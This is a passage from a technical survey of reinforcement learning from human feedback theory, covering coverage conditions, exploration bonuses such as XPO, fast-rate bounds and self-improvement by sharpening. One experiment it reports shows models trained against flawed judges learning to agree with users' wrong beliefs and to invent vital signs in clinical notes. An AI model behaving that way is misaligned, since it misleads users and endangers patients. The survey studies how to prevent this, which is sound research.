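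Song and colleagues had conjectured that PPO on an estimated reward cannot succeed in general if the data cover only the optimal policy. Liu proves a failure of this kind for the plug-in estimator, which estimates the rewards and transitions from the data and then computes the optimal penalised policy as if the estimates were exact. The proof is for the penalised objective itself, with observed rewards instead of preferences.

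In Liu's example, the reference policy takes one common action half the time, and this action leads to a good outcome 75% of the time. Otherwise it picks among rare actions, each with a 50% chance of a good outcome, and there are so many that each appears only about once in the data. A sizeable fraction appear exactly once and end well, so the plug-in estimator gives them a 100% chance of a good outcome and puts at least half of its probability on them. The expected loss is at least 9% of the value of a good outcome. The data cover the optimal policy well, and a pessimistic algorithm learns to take the common action. The KL penalty does not solve the earlier problem of a bad response that looks good by luck.

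The result requires a small β, below about 1/35 of the value of a good outcome, and even smaller if there are very many rare actions. Liu doesn't know whether pessimism is needed when β is large. In a simulation with a large β, the plug-in estimator did better than the pessimistic one. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a positive result for plain estimates, but its bound contains a factor exponential in R/β, so the two results are compatible.

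For problems with a single decision, Liu reports that Ji and colleagues settled the offline rate in 2026. With K possible actions and a single-policy coefficient C, the number of samples needed is of order

K · C / (ε · max(ε, β))

Halving the tolerance ε doubles the number of samples needed when ε is smaller than β, and quadruples it when ε is larger than β, as in problems with no penalty. The factor K makes the formula unusable for text unless responses share information through a model, but the formula shows that a smaller β can increase the number of samples needed even if coverage stays the same.

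Liu also extends the closed-form bound to problems with random events between actions, such as a user's replies to a model. If each action determines the next state and the total reward is at most R, the density ratio of a whole sequence is at most exp(R/β), regardless of its length. This bound can fail when there are random events. For example, in a series of gambles, each try might have an even chance of winning a large prize and otherwise lead to the next gamble. The optimal policy raises the probability of trying at every stage, so the density ratio of a losing sequence grows with each try, even though the sequence never earns the prize.

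Liu proves that the reference policy still covers such sequences up to a power law. Let H be the effective number of steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 6H, an event with a 1% chance under the optimal policy has at least a 0.006% chance under the reference policy. The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls.

### Coverage on the path to the learned policy

All these offline results take the data as given. A developer who can still choose which responses to send to the labellers may ask which policies those responses should cover. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who has a cheap but flawed judge, usually a language model, and can afford a few expert labels to correct it before training.

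Let r be the corrected reward and h the true one, and mix them in proportions that run gradually from all r to all h. Each mixture has its own optimal penalised policy, and together these policies form a path from the learned policy to the true optimum. The shortfall of the learned policy is at most

(1/(2β)) × (largest density ratio of any policy on the path to ρ) × (variance of h − r under ρ)

where ρ is the distribution of the responses sent for labelling. This follows from the identity for the shortfall, because the KL divergence between the two ends of the path is half of a weighted average of the variance of (h − r)/β along it. The labels therefore need to cover the learned policy, the true optimum and the policies between them, but not every policy in the class.

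Because h is unknown, the path is also unknown. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that h and r both lie within a certain distance of the judge's scores. For each response, they take the highest probability that any policy in the resulting set gives it, then rescale these values to sum to 1. They call the result the envelope distribution. It has the smallest possible worst-case density ratio, which equals the sum before rescaling. This is the same calculation as for coverability, applied to optimal penalised policies. The assumption about the judge makes it possible to compute the best data distribution, which was unknown in the 2022 online setting.

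In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The base model gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising against the uncorrected judge, with a penalty weight of 0.25, raised this rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the base model's answers left the rate above 33%, because few of those answers were wrong. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope distribution, the rate was 2.1%. The test favoured the method because the model could choose between only two answers and each label replaced the judge's score with the truth.

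A test on clinical notes was more realistic but used another language model in place of physicians. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as blood pressure. Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes, used the labels to revise the judge's instructions, and then trained the model. After training, 19.8% of the model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the eight labelled notes came from the base model, and 1.0% did when they came from the envelope distribution. The figure before training was 1.6%. The model used in place of physicians rated the envelope version only slightly higher than the untrained model (0.658 against 0.651), so the main benefit was avoiding harm.

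Sampling from the envelope distribution reduces the number of labels needed. In a simple model with K bad responses that share a probability of δ under the base model, labelling the base model's samples takes on the order of (K/δ) · log K labels, while labelling samples from the envelope distribution takes about K · log K. The developer still has to generate the rare responses. One way is to train a model against the uncorrected judge and reject most of its responses, but the share accepted can be extremely small when β is small. The alternative is to train a model with a bonus for responses that are improbable under the judge-trained model, which avoids the rejected samples but requires another training run.

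## Exploration bonuses in 2024: learning beyond what the reference model samples

An online algorithm can get feedback on a new response only if its policy generates that response. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, published in May 2024, Xie and colleagues proved that the usual online method can fail to generate a good response for a very long time. They also proved that adding one term to the training loss removes the problem, if the algorithm can minimise the resulting loss exactly.

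### Direct preference optimisation, offline and online

DPO treats every policy as an implied reward model, with a reward of β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, and picks the policy that best predicts the preferences in the data. If a labeller preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss on that pair is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward difference of z.

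In online DPO, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, the current policy generates both responses in each round, and the algorithm refits the policy to all the pairs judged so far. Iterative DPO does the same with large batches and fewer updates, and both methods explore passively.

### How passive exploration gets stuck

Xie and colleagues prove the failure with one prompt and two responses. The good response has a reward of 1 and the ordinary one ½. The reference model writes the good response with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is about one in 268,000 at β = 0.01. A policy that always writes the good response has a penalty of 1/8 but gains almost ½ in reward over the reference model, so the optimal penalised policy writes it nearly every time. The policy class contains only this optimal policy and the reference model.

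Online DPO starts from the reference model, so nearly every pair it samples contains two copies of the ordinary response. Comparing identical responses gives no information, so both policies in the class have the same loss on such a pair, log 2. The proof assumes that the algorithm keeps the reference model when there is a tie, as gradient training would, because the gradient on two identical responses is zero. The policy therefore doesn't change until it samples the good response by chance.

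With probability at least 1/e (37%), the good response does not appear in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, and the policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum throughout. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01, where the actual shortfall is close to 3/8, and about 36 billion rounds at β = 0.005. Coverability, the smallest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve, is at most 2 in both cases because there are only two responses. Xie and colleagues note that offline and iterative DPO fail in the same way.

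The example is stronger evidence about how many samples the algorithm needs than about how many labels it needs. A developer could skip labelling pairs of identical responses, and would then need very few labels but just as many samples. This wouldn't help much with real text, where two mediocre responses are rarely identical. From the labels on those pairs, the algorithm would learn something about mediocre responses but nothing about the good one.

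More favourable results for sampling without a bonus do not contradict this. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves a regret bound for such sampling under the Bradley-Terry model that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the bound retains a factor of (1/β)·exp(2/β), which is very large when β is small.

### The XPO algorithm

Xie and colleagues call their algorithm XPO. Each round goes as follows.

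1. The current policy writes one response to a new prompt, and the reference model writes another, ỹ.
2. A person judges the pair, and the algorithm adds it to the data.
3. The algorithm chooses the policy in Π that minimises the DPO loss on all the pairs so far, plus α · Σ log π(ỹ | x).

The sum runs over all responses sampled from the reference model so far, and α sets the weight of the extra term. The term lowers the loss of policies that give little probability to the reference model's usual responses. On average, it favours policies with a large forward KL divergence from the reference model.

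In the two-response example, the first round almost certainly produces an uninformative pair, so the two policies tie on the DPO loss. The optimal policy gives the ordinary response a probability of exp(−37.5) at β = 0.01, so any positive α breaks the tie in favour of that policy, and XPO generates the good response in the second round. If the rare response had been worse and the class had contained a policy that favoured it, XPO would have generated it too, and the labels would then have been evidence against it.

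This is optimism, the same principle as in GOLF, although XPO never computes an upper bound on a reward. Let r_π be the reward implied by π, and let V_π be the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy could reach if r_π were the true reward. The closed form gives

β log π(ỹ | x) = β log π_ref(ỹ | x) + r_π(x, ỹ) − V_π(x)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, so lowering log π(ỹ | x) raises V_π − r_π(x, ỹ), the predicted advantage of the best policy over the reference model's response. GOLF picks the candidate with the highest prediction among those that fit the data, whereas XPO balances fit and prediction in a single loss.

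Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, analyse a bonus for a high V alone, without XPO's subtraction of r_π(x, ỹ). They attribute this bonus to two papers that appeared at about the same time as XPO. Adding a constant to every reward raises V by that constant, but it changes neither the optimal policy nor any predicted preference. The bonus therefore doesn't favour one policy over another, and Li and colleagues prove that training with it gives the same policies as training without it. Their proof doesn't apply to XPO, because subtracting r_π(x, ỹ) cancels the constant. Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that push more strongly towards responses that are rarer under the reference model, and they report better results than with passive exploration.

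### Why the added term leads to learning

The proof starts from an exact formula for the shortfall of a policy. Let e_π(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y), the difference between the implied reward and the true one, up to a constant. Then, for a given prompt,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β · (average of log π(ỹ) − log π*(ỹ)) + (average of e_π(y) − average of e_π(ỹ))

where y comes from π and ỹ from the reference model. The first part is large when the policy is less optimistic than the optimal policy, and XPO's added term keeps it small. The second part is the error in the predicted reward difference between the current policy's response and the reference model's. If π is the reference model itself, as in the example where online DPO is stuck, the second part is zero and the whole shortfall of about 3/8 comes from the first.

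This explains why XPO takes one response of each pair from the reference model. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and the formula uses the difference between a response from the current policy and one from the reference model, so XPO collects judgments on such pairs. If both responses came from the current policy, a policy that always wrote the same response would get no information about the alternatives. Xie and colleagues state that sampling both from the current policy can make the algorithm explore too little when β is small, even if the reference model has good coverage. The argument also holds if the second response comes from any other fixed policy, or from some mixtures of past policies.

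The formula requires small errors on responses from the current policy, but the data come from earlier policies. Xie and colleagues close this remaining gap with the argument they used for GOLF in 2022, that low coverability limits how often a policy can produce responses that earlier policies rarely produced.

### What the bound guarantees

After T rounds, the shortfall of the best policy that XPO has found is, with high probability, at most of order

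(V_max + R) · exp(2R) · √(C_cov · log|Π| / T)

with further logarithmic factors left out. R is the range of the reward, and V_max limits how far the policies in the class can move from the reference model. To get within ε of the optimum, XPO therefore needs a number of labels proportional to C_cov · log|Π| / ε². No density ratio to the reference model appears, and neither does exp(1/β). In the two-response example, halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 multiplies the waiting time of online DPO by about 268,000, but the bound for XPO stays the same. This also lets β shrink as T grows, so the theorem yields a guarantee about the reward itself.

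The theorem makes three demands:

- **Realisability.** The policy class must contain the optimal penalised policy.
- **Bounded log ratios.** For every policy in the class and every response, |log(π/π_ref)| must be at most V_max/β. Policies that have the closed form for some reward between 0 and R satisfy this with V_max = R. Xie and colleagues describe XPO as exploring "outside the support of the initial model", but the assumption rules out responses to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero. The guarantee is about responses that it could write but almost never does.
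- **Exact minimisation.** The algorithm must find the policy with the lowest loss in every round. This problem is non-convex because of the optimistic term, even for simple log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder as β falls. It becomes convex when β is larger than about R, but the optimal policy can then make no response more than about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does.

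The analysis of XPO shows that the number of labels needed for online preference learning can depend on coverability rather than on how well the reference model covers good responses. Coverability is low only if the policy class is limited enough. Xie and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that doesn't need low coverability. If the reward is linear in d known features, the number of labels grows as d²/ε², however many responses there are.

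The theorem does not establish whether XPO can be run efficiently. To choose the next policy, XPO may have to find one that produces a good response no earlier policy has produced. The added term is computed only on the reference model's own responses, and it lowers their probability without specifying which other responses should become more likely. In a class of two policies, the probability can go to only one place, but in a neural network it could go to nonsense, depending on how the network generalises. Foster and colleagues proved a year later that the number of responses an algorithm must sample depends on the reference model's coverage, even when the number of labels does not.

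An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with three iterations of XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for iterative DPO. This is weak evidence for the theory because Xie and colleagues caution that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, and because they drew both responses from the current model.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) claims a much larger gain. It trains a network to estimate its own uncertainty and selects the responses whose labels should be most informative. It claims this could reduce the data needed a thousandfold compared with offline RLHF, a figure that combines the benefits of online learning and active exploration. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises earlier DPO-style methods for using a uniform bonus across tasks,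 and calculates the bonus from past data instead.

### Large differences in reward

The factor exp(2R) in XPO's bound becomes exp(4R) in the number of labels. That factor is about 55 for R = 1, 160,000 for R = 3 and 2 × 10^17 for R = 10. Xie and colleagues called an exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an algorithm can avoid this dependence by changing what it compares the new responses with.

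The factor arises because the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly flat when one response is much better than the other. A response whose reward is 10 higher than the reference model's loses about 45 comparisons in a million, and one whose reward is 11 higher loses about 17. Telling these two responses apart would take on the order of 100,000 comparisons with the reference model, but only a few dozen direct comparisons between them. Chen and colleagues point out that large rewards are realistic because some questions have a single correct answer that people nearly always prefer.

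Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the comparison policy periodically. It starts with the reference model, which the current policy learns to beat over a set number of rounds. The resulting policy becomes the new comparison policy, and the process repeats. SE-POPO also bases the bonus on the predicted probability of beating the comparison policy instead of on the predicted reward.

Suppose the comparison policy is much worse than the optimum. The optimum would beat it almost every time, and the new policy learns to win nearly as often, so its reward must be higher by at least a constant amount. After about R repetitions, the comparison policy is good enough that the curve is no longer flat. From then on, a small shortfall in win rate means a small shortfall in reward, with a conversion factor proportional to R. The total number of labels is of order

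d · R^7 · log|ℛ| / ε²

where ℛ is the set of candidate reward functions and d is the number of known features that determine the preference probabilities. For R = 10, the factor R^7 is ten million. The main theorem assumes that these probabilities are linear in the features, though Chen and colleagues extend it to more general classes.

Reference coverage still plays a small part. The analysis requires β to be very small and assumes a bounded KL divergence between the policy with the highest reward and the reference model. Coverage affects this divergence only through its logarithm. For example, if the highest-reward policy always writes the same response, lowering that response's probability under the reference model from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the divergence. As with XPO, the theorem does not address how hard it is to find the required policy in each round.

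Chen and colleagues tested the role of the comparison policy with iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. When one response in each pair came from the initial model, the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third iterations. It kept changing more noticeably when both came from the latest policy. This fits the explanation that comparisons with an easily beaten policy stop being informative. The full SE-POPO algorithm was too slow to run because its bonus requires new samples during each update, so Chen and colleagues dropped part of the bonus. This version scored 40.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for iterative DPO. Its lead over XPO is smaller than the variation between runs that Xie and colleagues had reported on the same test.

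### Transfer from imperfect reward models

A developer often has other reward models that partly match human preferences, such as one trained for another language or a large language model used as a judge. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) studies how to use several of them when nobody knows which is best. Huang and colleagues choose among them by how well the policy trained on each one covers the optimal policy.

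Coverage of an unknown policy is hard to measure, but the KL penalty connects it to something easier. The shortfall of a policy π is β times its KL divergence from π*, so a policy with a small shortfall must be close to π*. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no density ratio between π* and the policies under consideration exceeds exp(2R/β). Together, these two facts limit the average density ratio:

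average of π*(y | x) / π(y | x), over responses from π* ≤ 1 + κ · (shortfall of π) / β

where κ is of order exp(2R/β). A policy with a high enough value therefore also covers the optimal policy, and the developer can collect data with the best available policy without giving up exploration. This is not true without the penalty. Two policies that each always write a different response can have almost the same reward, yet neither covers the other at all.

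This bound weakens as κ grows. At R = 1 and β = 1, κ is about 9, and a policy with a shortfall of 0.1 has an average density ratio of less than 2. At β = 0.1, κ is about 485 million, and guaranteeing the same ratio requires a shortfall below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound is therefore of little use when the optimal policy has to move far from the reference model.

Huang and colleagues build an algorithm, TPO, on this inequality. It spends some rounds on an online method such as XPO and the others, the transfer rounds, on the candidate policy with the highest estimated value. The candidates are the policies trained on the imperfect reward models, plus one that an offline method computes from all the data collected so far. For about the first W²/Δ² rounds, the regret from the transfer rounds depends on the number W of imperfect reward models and not on coverability. Here Δ is the shortfall of the best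 policy trained on those models. With four models and a Δ of 0.05, this phase lasts about 6,400 rounds.

Later, the policy computed from the accumulated data takes over. Its shortfall eventually shrinks as 1/√T with no dependence on coverability, even without imperfect reward models to start from. Huang and colleagues present this as a strict improvement on earlier bounds, including XPO's, but the new bound applies only once the average shortfall of the data-collecting policies is small compared with β/κ. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, XPO's rate implies that this takes more than 10^19 rounds, so at small β the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

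For practical use, Huang and colleagues replace the value estimates with win rates against the current policy, which are much easier to estimate. The algorithm collects data with a source policy as long as that policy beats the current one, and otherwise continues with ordinary online training. They report that this helped in a summarisation task with an 80-million-parameter model, where a reward model took the place of human judges.

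## Fast learning rates from 2024 to 2026, and the constant that hides coverage

In XPO's guarantee, the number of labels grows as 1/ε², the usual rate for problems with no KL penalty. From late 2024, theorists proved that the penalty allows faster learning, where the number of labels grows as 1/ε and regret grows as log T instead of √T. One of these results holds for passive exploration, but its bound contains a constant that becomes very large when β is small.

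### Why small errors in the reward cost so little

Suppose an algorithm estimates the reward as r̂ and adopts the policy π̂ that would be optimal if r̂ were correct. Let Δ = r̂ − r be the error. Because π̂ maximises the estimated objective,

shortfall ≤ (average of Δ over responses from π̂) − (average of Δ over responses from π*)

Earlier analyses bounded the two averages separately. If no error exceeds 0.01, this gives a shortfall of at most 0.02. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, found a much tighter bound. Both policies have the closed form, with rewards that differ by Δ, so their probabilities differ by a proportion of order Δ/β and the two averages nearly cancel. What remains is

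shortfall ≤ (1/β) × (average of Δ² over responses from π_mix)

where π_mix is the optimal policy for some mixture of r̂ and r. At β = 0.1, errors of 0.01 now cost at most 0.001. The new bound is better only while the errors are smaller than about 2β.

With n labels, the typical error is of order 1/√n. Getting the shortfall down to ε takes about 1/ε² labels under the old bound and about 1/(βε) under the new one. For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, that is a million labels against 10,000. Online, the old bound is the sum of 1/√t over T rounds, or about 2√T, and the new one is the sum of 1/(βt), or about (1/β) · log T. After a million rounds with the same β, these are about 2,000 and 140.

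The improvement comes from the shape of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the objective is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest estimated reward, and a tiny error in the estimates can switch it to a different response. The KL penalty is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. This gives the objective a rounded peak, near which a small error moves the policy only slightly and lowers the objective only in proportion to the square of that movement. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove that other strongly convex penalties also give the fast rate.

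The new bound averages the squared error over responses from π_mix, but the labels are for responses from whichever policies collected the data. The results below differ mainly in how they handle this mismatch.

### Coverage as a one-off cost

Zhao and colleagues bridge it by assuming that the reference model covers the possible differences between reward functions. Their coefficient D² is the smallest number such that, for any two candidate reward functions and any response,

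(their difference on that response)² ≤ D² × (their average squared difference on the reference model's responses)

For preferences, the definition ignores any difference that is the same for all responses to a prompt, because comparisons cannot reveal it.

In a linear model, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features φ(x, y). If Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the reference model's responses, the condition holds whenever φᵀΣ⁻¹φ ≤ D² for every response. The left side is large when a response combines features in a way that is rare among the reference model's responses. Some data distribution always achieves a D² of order d, but the reference model's D² may be much larger.

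D² can be small even when density ratios are huge. Suppose a good response has a probability of one in a million. If its reward is unrelated to that of any other response, D² is about a million. But if the reward depends on five features that also vary among ordinary responses, D² might be 10, because labels on ordinary responses are enough to predict that the rare one is good.

The algorithm collects labels in two batches.

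1. The reference model writes on the order of D²/β² responses. The algorithm fits a reward function to their labels and computes the optimal penalised policy for it.
2. This intermediate policy writes on the order of 1/(βε) responses. The algorithm refits the reward to all the labels and computes the final policy.

The first batch makes the estimated reward accurate to within about β on every response. By the closed form, no density ratio between π_mix and the intermediate policy then exceeds e⁴, or about 55, so the second batch covers the responses that matter. The total is of order

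D²/β² + 1/(βε)

multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions and, for preferences, by a factor exponential in the range of the reward. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that coverage is now an added cost instead of a multiplier. When they assume coverage of a KL ball, as Song and colleagues did, they get only C_KL/(βε), in which coverage still multiplies the cost.

A term that is only added to the total can still be the larger part of it. With D² = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the first batch contains about 1,000 labels and the second about 10,000, ignoring constants. If D² is instead a million, the first batch grows to 100 million labels and is larger than the second unless ε is below 10⁻⁷.

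Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/(βε) or 1/ε² labels, whichever is smaller. The fast rate is therefore the best possible, and it helps only when ε is smaller than β. Their lower bound does not contain D, so it does not show that the first batch is necessary.

### Logarithmic regret and the eluder dimension

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a largely overlapping team, dropped the assumption about D and went back to active exploration. Its algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward of each response and then applies the closed form. According to Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, its regret is of order

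(1/β) · d_E · log N · log T

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d_E is the eluder dimension. KL-UCB observes noisy rewards directly, so this result does not cover comparisons.

The eluder dimension measures how often new responses can have rewards that earlier labels leave uncertain. A response's reward is uncertain if two candidate reward functions agree closely on everything labelled so far but disagree about this response. The eluder dimension is the sum of this uncertainty, capped at 1 per round, over the worst possible sequence of T responses. For K responses with unrelated rewards, it is about K · log T, since a few labels remove most of the uncertainty about each response. Like coverability, it does not depend on the reference model, but it depends on the candidate reward functions rather than on which responses policies can produce.

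A bonus removes the need for a coverage assumption because it makes the estimated reward very likely to be too high rather than too low. The current policy then favours the responses whose rewards are most overestimated, so the average squared error is at least as large on its own responses as on those of π_mix. The algorithm is collecting labels on the current policy's responses.

### Greedy sampling

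*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves logarithmic regret for an algorithm that learns from comparisons instead of rewards and uses no exploration bonus. In each round, the current policy writes one response, the reference model writes another, and a person compares them. The algorithm then finds the reward function that best fits all the comparisons so far and uses the optimal penalised policy for that function as the new current policy. For general preferences, it uses the equilibrium of the estimated game instead.

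The main theorem bounds the regret by a quantity of order

exp(1/β) · d_E · log(NT)

for rewards between 0 and 1. The exponential factor comes from the step that bridges the gap. The labels limit the error on responses from the current policy, and the proof needs a limit on responses from π_mix. Both policies stay within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference model, so no density ratio between them exceeds exp(2/β). The proof multiplies the error by this worst case, and no separate coverage assumption is needed. The offline version does the same. The dataset only has to cover responses typical of the reference model, and the exponential factor accounts for the distance from there to the optimal policy.

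The detailed proofs give larger constants than the theorem. For the Bradley-Terry model, the factor is about 11 · (1/β) · exp(2/β), and for general preferences it contains exp(9/β).

### Why this does not contradict the failure of passive exploration

Greedy sampling explores passively and starts from the reference model, so in Xie and colleagues' two-response example it takes just as long as online DPO to sample the good response. At β = 0.01, its regret grows by about 3/8 per round during that time, reaching roughly 50,000 after 134,000 rounds. The bound for greedy sampling is far larger, because exp(1/β) exceeds 10⁴³ at this β.

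The bound is informative only when the penalty is strong. The shortfall in any round is at most 2, so regret over T rounds cannot exceed 2T, and any bound above 2T is uninformative. At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000. With d_E = 10 and log(NT) = 20, the bound stays above 2T for the first two million rounds. With the constant from the detailed proof, it stays above 2T for trillions of rounds. At β = 1, that constant is only about 80. Passive sampling works in this case because the optimal policy puts little probability on responses that the reference model rarely generates.

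The paper's experiments are all in this range. They use six possible responses and values of β from 1/3 to 1, where no density ratio can exceed about 20. At β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus, but the curves had a similar shape. This result supports the logarithmic rate, but the experiments do not test greedy sampling with poor coverage.

The paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary, but the two-response example suggests that some such factor is. Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, the correct one and one that rates both responses equally. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the second, it gets stuck just as online DPO does, and its regret by the time the good response appears is of order exp(1/(8β)).

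### Which exponential factors can be removed

With a bonus, the wait in this example no longer depends on β. At first, KL-UCB rates both untested responses at the maximum of 1, so its policy equals the reference model. As labels on the ordinary response accumulate, its optimistic estimate falls towards ½, while the good response's estimate stays at 1. The policy starts to favour the good response once the bonus on the ordinary one drops below 3/8. With a planned horizon of a million rounds and a 5% error probability, this takes about 250 rounds.

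Ji and colleagues prove nearly exact bounds for this kind of problem, a multi-armed bandit with K unrelated responses, no prompts and directly observed rewards. They find two regimes:

- When T is below about K/β², the regret of KL-UCB is of order √(KT), as if there were no penalty.
- When T is above K/β², it is of order (K/β) · log²T.

Logarithmic factors in K are left out. Applied to this setting, the 2025 bound has K² instead of K. For K = 10 responses, the fast regime begins after about 1,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

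They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The lower bounds are of order √(KT) in the first regime and (K/β) · log(β²T/K) in the second, so the upper bound is too high by at most about a factor of log T. A factor of 1/β is therefore unavoidable, but an exponential factor can be avoided, at least when the learner observes rewards. The worst cases use a uniform reference model, so their difficulty comes from the number of unknown rewards, not from poor coverage. For text, K would be the number of possible responses, so these bounds are not very informative about language models unless the reward of one response gives information about the rewards of others.

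Lee and colleagues remove exp(1/β) for comparisons and keep greedy sampling, but they draw the second response from an exploration policy ρ instead of the reference model. Responses from ρ must vary in every direction of the feature space, which means that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under ρ must be at least some positive number C_min. In their preference model, the features of the two responses and an unknown matrix determine the probability that one beats the other. This allows cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

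The regret is at most of order

(1/β) · (d⁴/C_min) · log²T

or d² · √(T/C_min), whichever is smaller, with further logarithmic factors left out. The second bound does not depend on β, so the guarantee survives as the penalty disappears. Both also contain a factor that grows as the strongest preferences approach certainty. Since 1/C_min is at least d, the first bound grows at least as d⁵, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features.

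The coverage assumption takes the place of the earlier exponential factor. In the two-response example, with a separate feature for each response, C_min is the smaller of the two probabilities under ρ. If ρ is the reference model, 1/C_min is about 268,000 at β = 0.01. If ρ gives each response a probability of one half, 1/C_min is 2. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers can approximate such a policy by sampling from several language models or at different temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of tokens is). That may vary the style of responses, but it won't necessarily produce a good response to which all the models assign a very low probability.

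The table compares how the bounds depend on β.

| Result | Feedback | Factor from β | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 | Other main factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, first batch | Rewards or comparisons | 1/β² | 100 | 10,000 | D² |
| Ji and colleagues, KL-UCB | Rewards | 1/β | 10 | 100 | K |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Bradley-Terry proof | Comparisons | (1/β) · exp(2/β) | 5 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10⁸⁸ | d_E |
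| Lee and colleagues | Comparisons | 1/β | 10 | 100 | d⁴/C_min |

Every one of these results that gives a logarithmic rate from comparisons has either the exponential factor or a coverage assumption. XPO has neither, but its rate is the slower 1/ε².

All these bounds count labels, and they assume that the algorithm can sample from the optimal penalised policy for any estimated reward. Zhao and colleagues mention rejection sampling as one way to do this. The reference model generates responses, and the algorithm keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). In the two-response example at β = 0.01, KL-UCB needs only about 250 labels before it switches to the good response, but with rejection sampling it would need about 268,000 draws to obtain one copy of that response.

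## The sharpening account of self-improvement, from December 2024

The bounds on labels leave out the work of drawing responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied a problem in which this is most of the work, because no person gives feedback. A language model writes responses, scores them itself and trains on the high-scoring ones. Several groups had reported since 2022 that such training improves a model. This is puzzling because the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model can't gain information by processing its own output.

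The proposed explanation is that recognising a good response is often easier than producing one, so a model may score good responses highly but rarely generate them. Training on these scores makes the model more likely to generate the responses it already rates highly, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening. This saves computation after training, because a single sample gives the user a response that would otherwise have taken many samples to find.

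### The self-reward and the sharpened model

A self-reward is any score computed from the model alone, such as the grade it gives when prompted to mark its own answer. The theory uses the simplest one, the log-probability of the whole response:

r_self(x, y) = log π_base(y | x)

The target y*(x) is then the base model's most likely response. Ordinary greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, so each full response starting with A has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that full response has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a 6% response. Finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model, but computing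 the probability of a given response is easy.

A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. If several responses tie for the highest probability, their total probability counts. Getting δ below one half is usually enough, because if a unique y* has a probability above one half, each of its tokens does too, given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding finds it.

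With y* as the optimal response, response coverage is

C_base = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)

This measure is strict for long text. If a model gives each token of its most likely 200-token solution a probability of 90%, the whole solution has a probability of about one in 1.4 billion. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that count nearly maximal responses and need much less coverage.

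### Best-of-N sampling and its distillation

In best-of-N sampling, the self-reward now decides which response to keep. If y* has probability p, all N draws miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N ≤ exp(−Np) ≤ 1/(Np)

Averaging 1/(Np) over prompts gives C_base/N, so N = C_base/ε draws per prompt keep the average chance of a miss below ε. If C_base is 20 and ε is 0.05, N is 400. A single prompt with p = 0.05 would need 60 draws for the same chance of a miss. The extra draws cover prompts that are much harder than average.

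Drawing hundreds of responses for every user would be expensive, so the first training method does this work in advance:

1. Draw N responses from the base model for each of n training prompts.
2. Keep the most likely response to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses.

This distils best-of-N sampling into the model. Huang and colleagues prove that it produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model with about log|Π|/(δε) prompts and (C_base/ε) · log(1/δ) draws per prompt. The total number of draws is of order

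C_base · log|Π| · log(1/δ) / (δε²)

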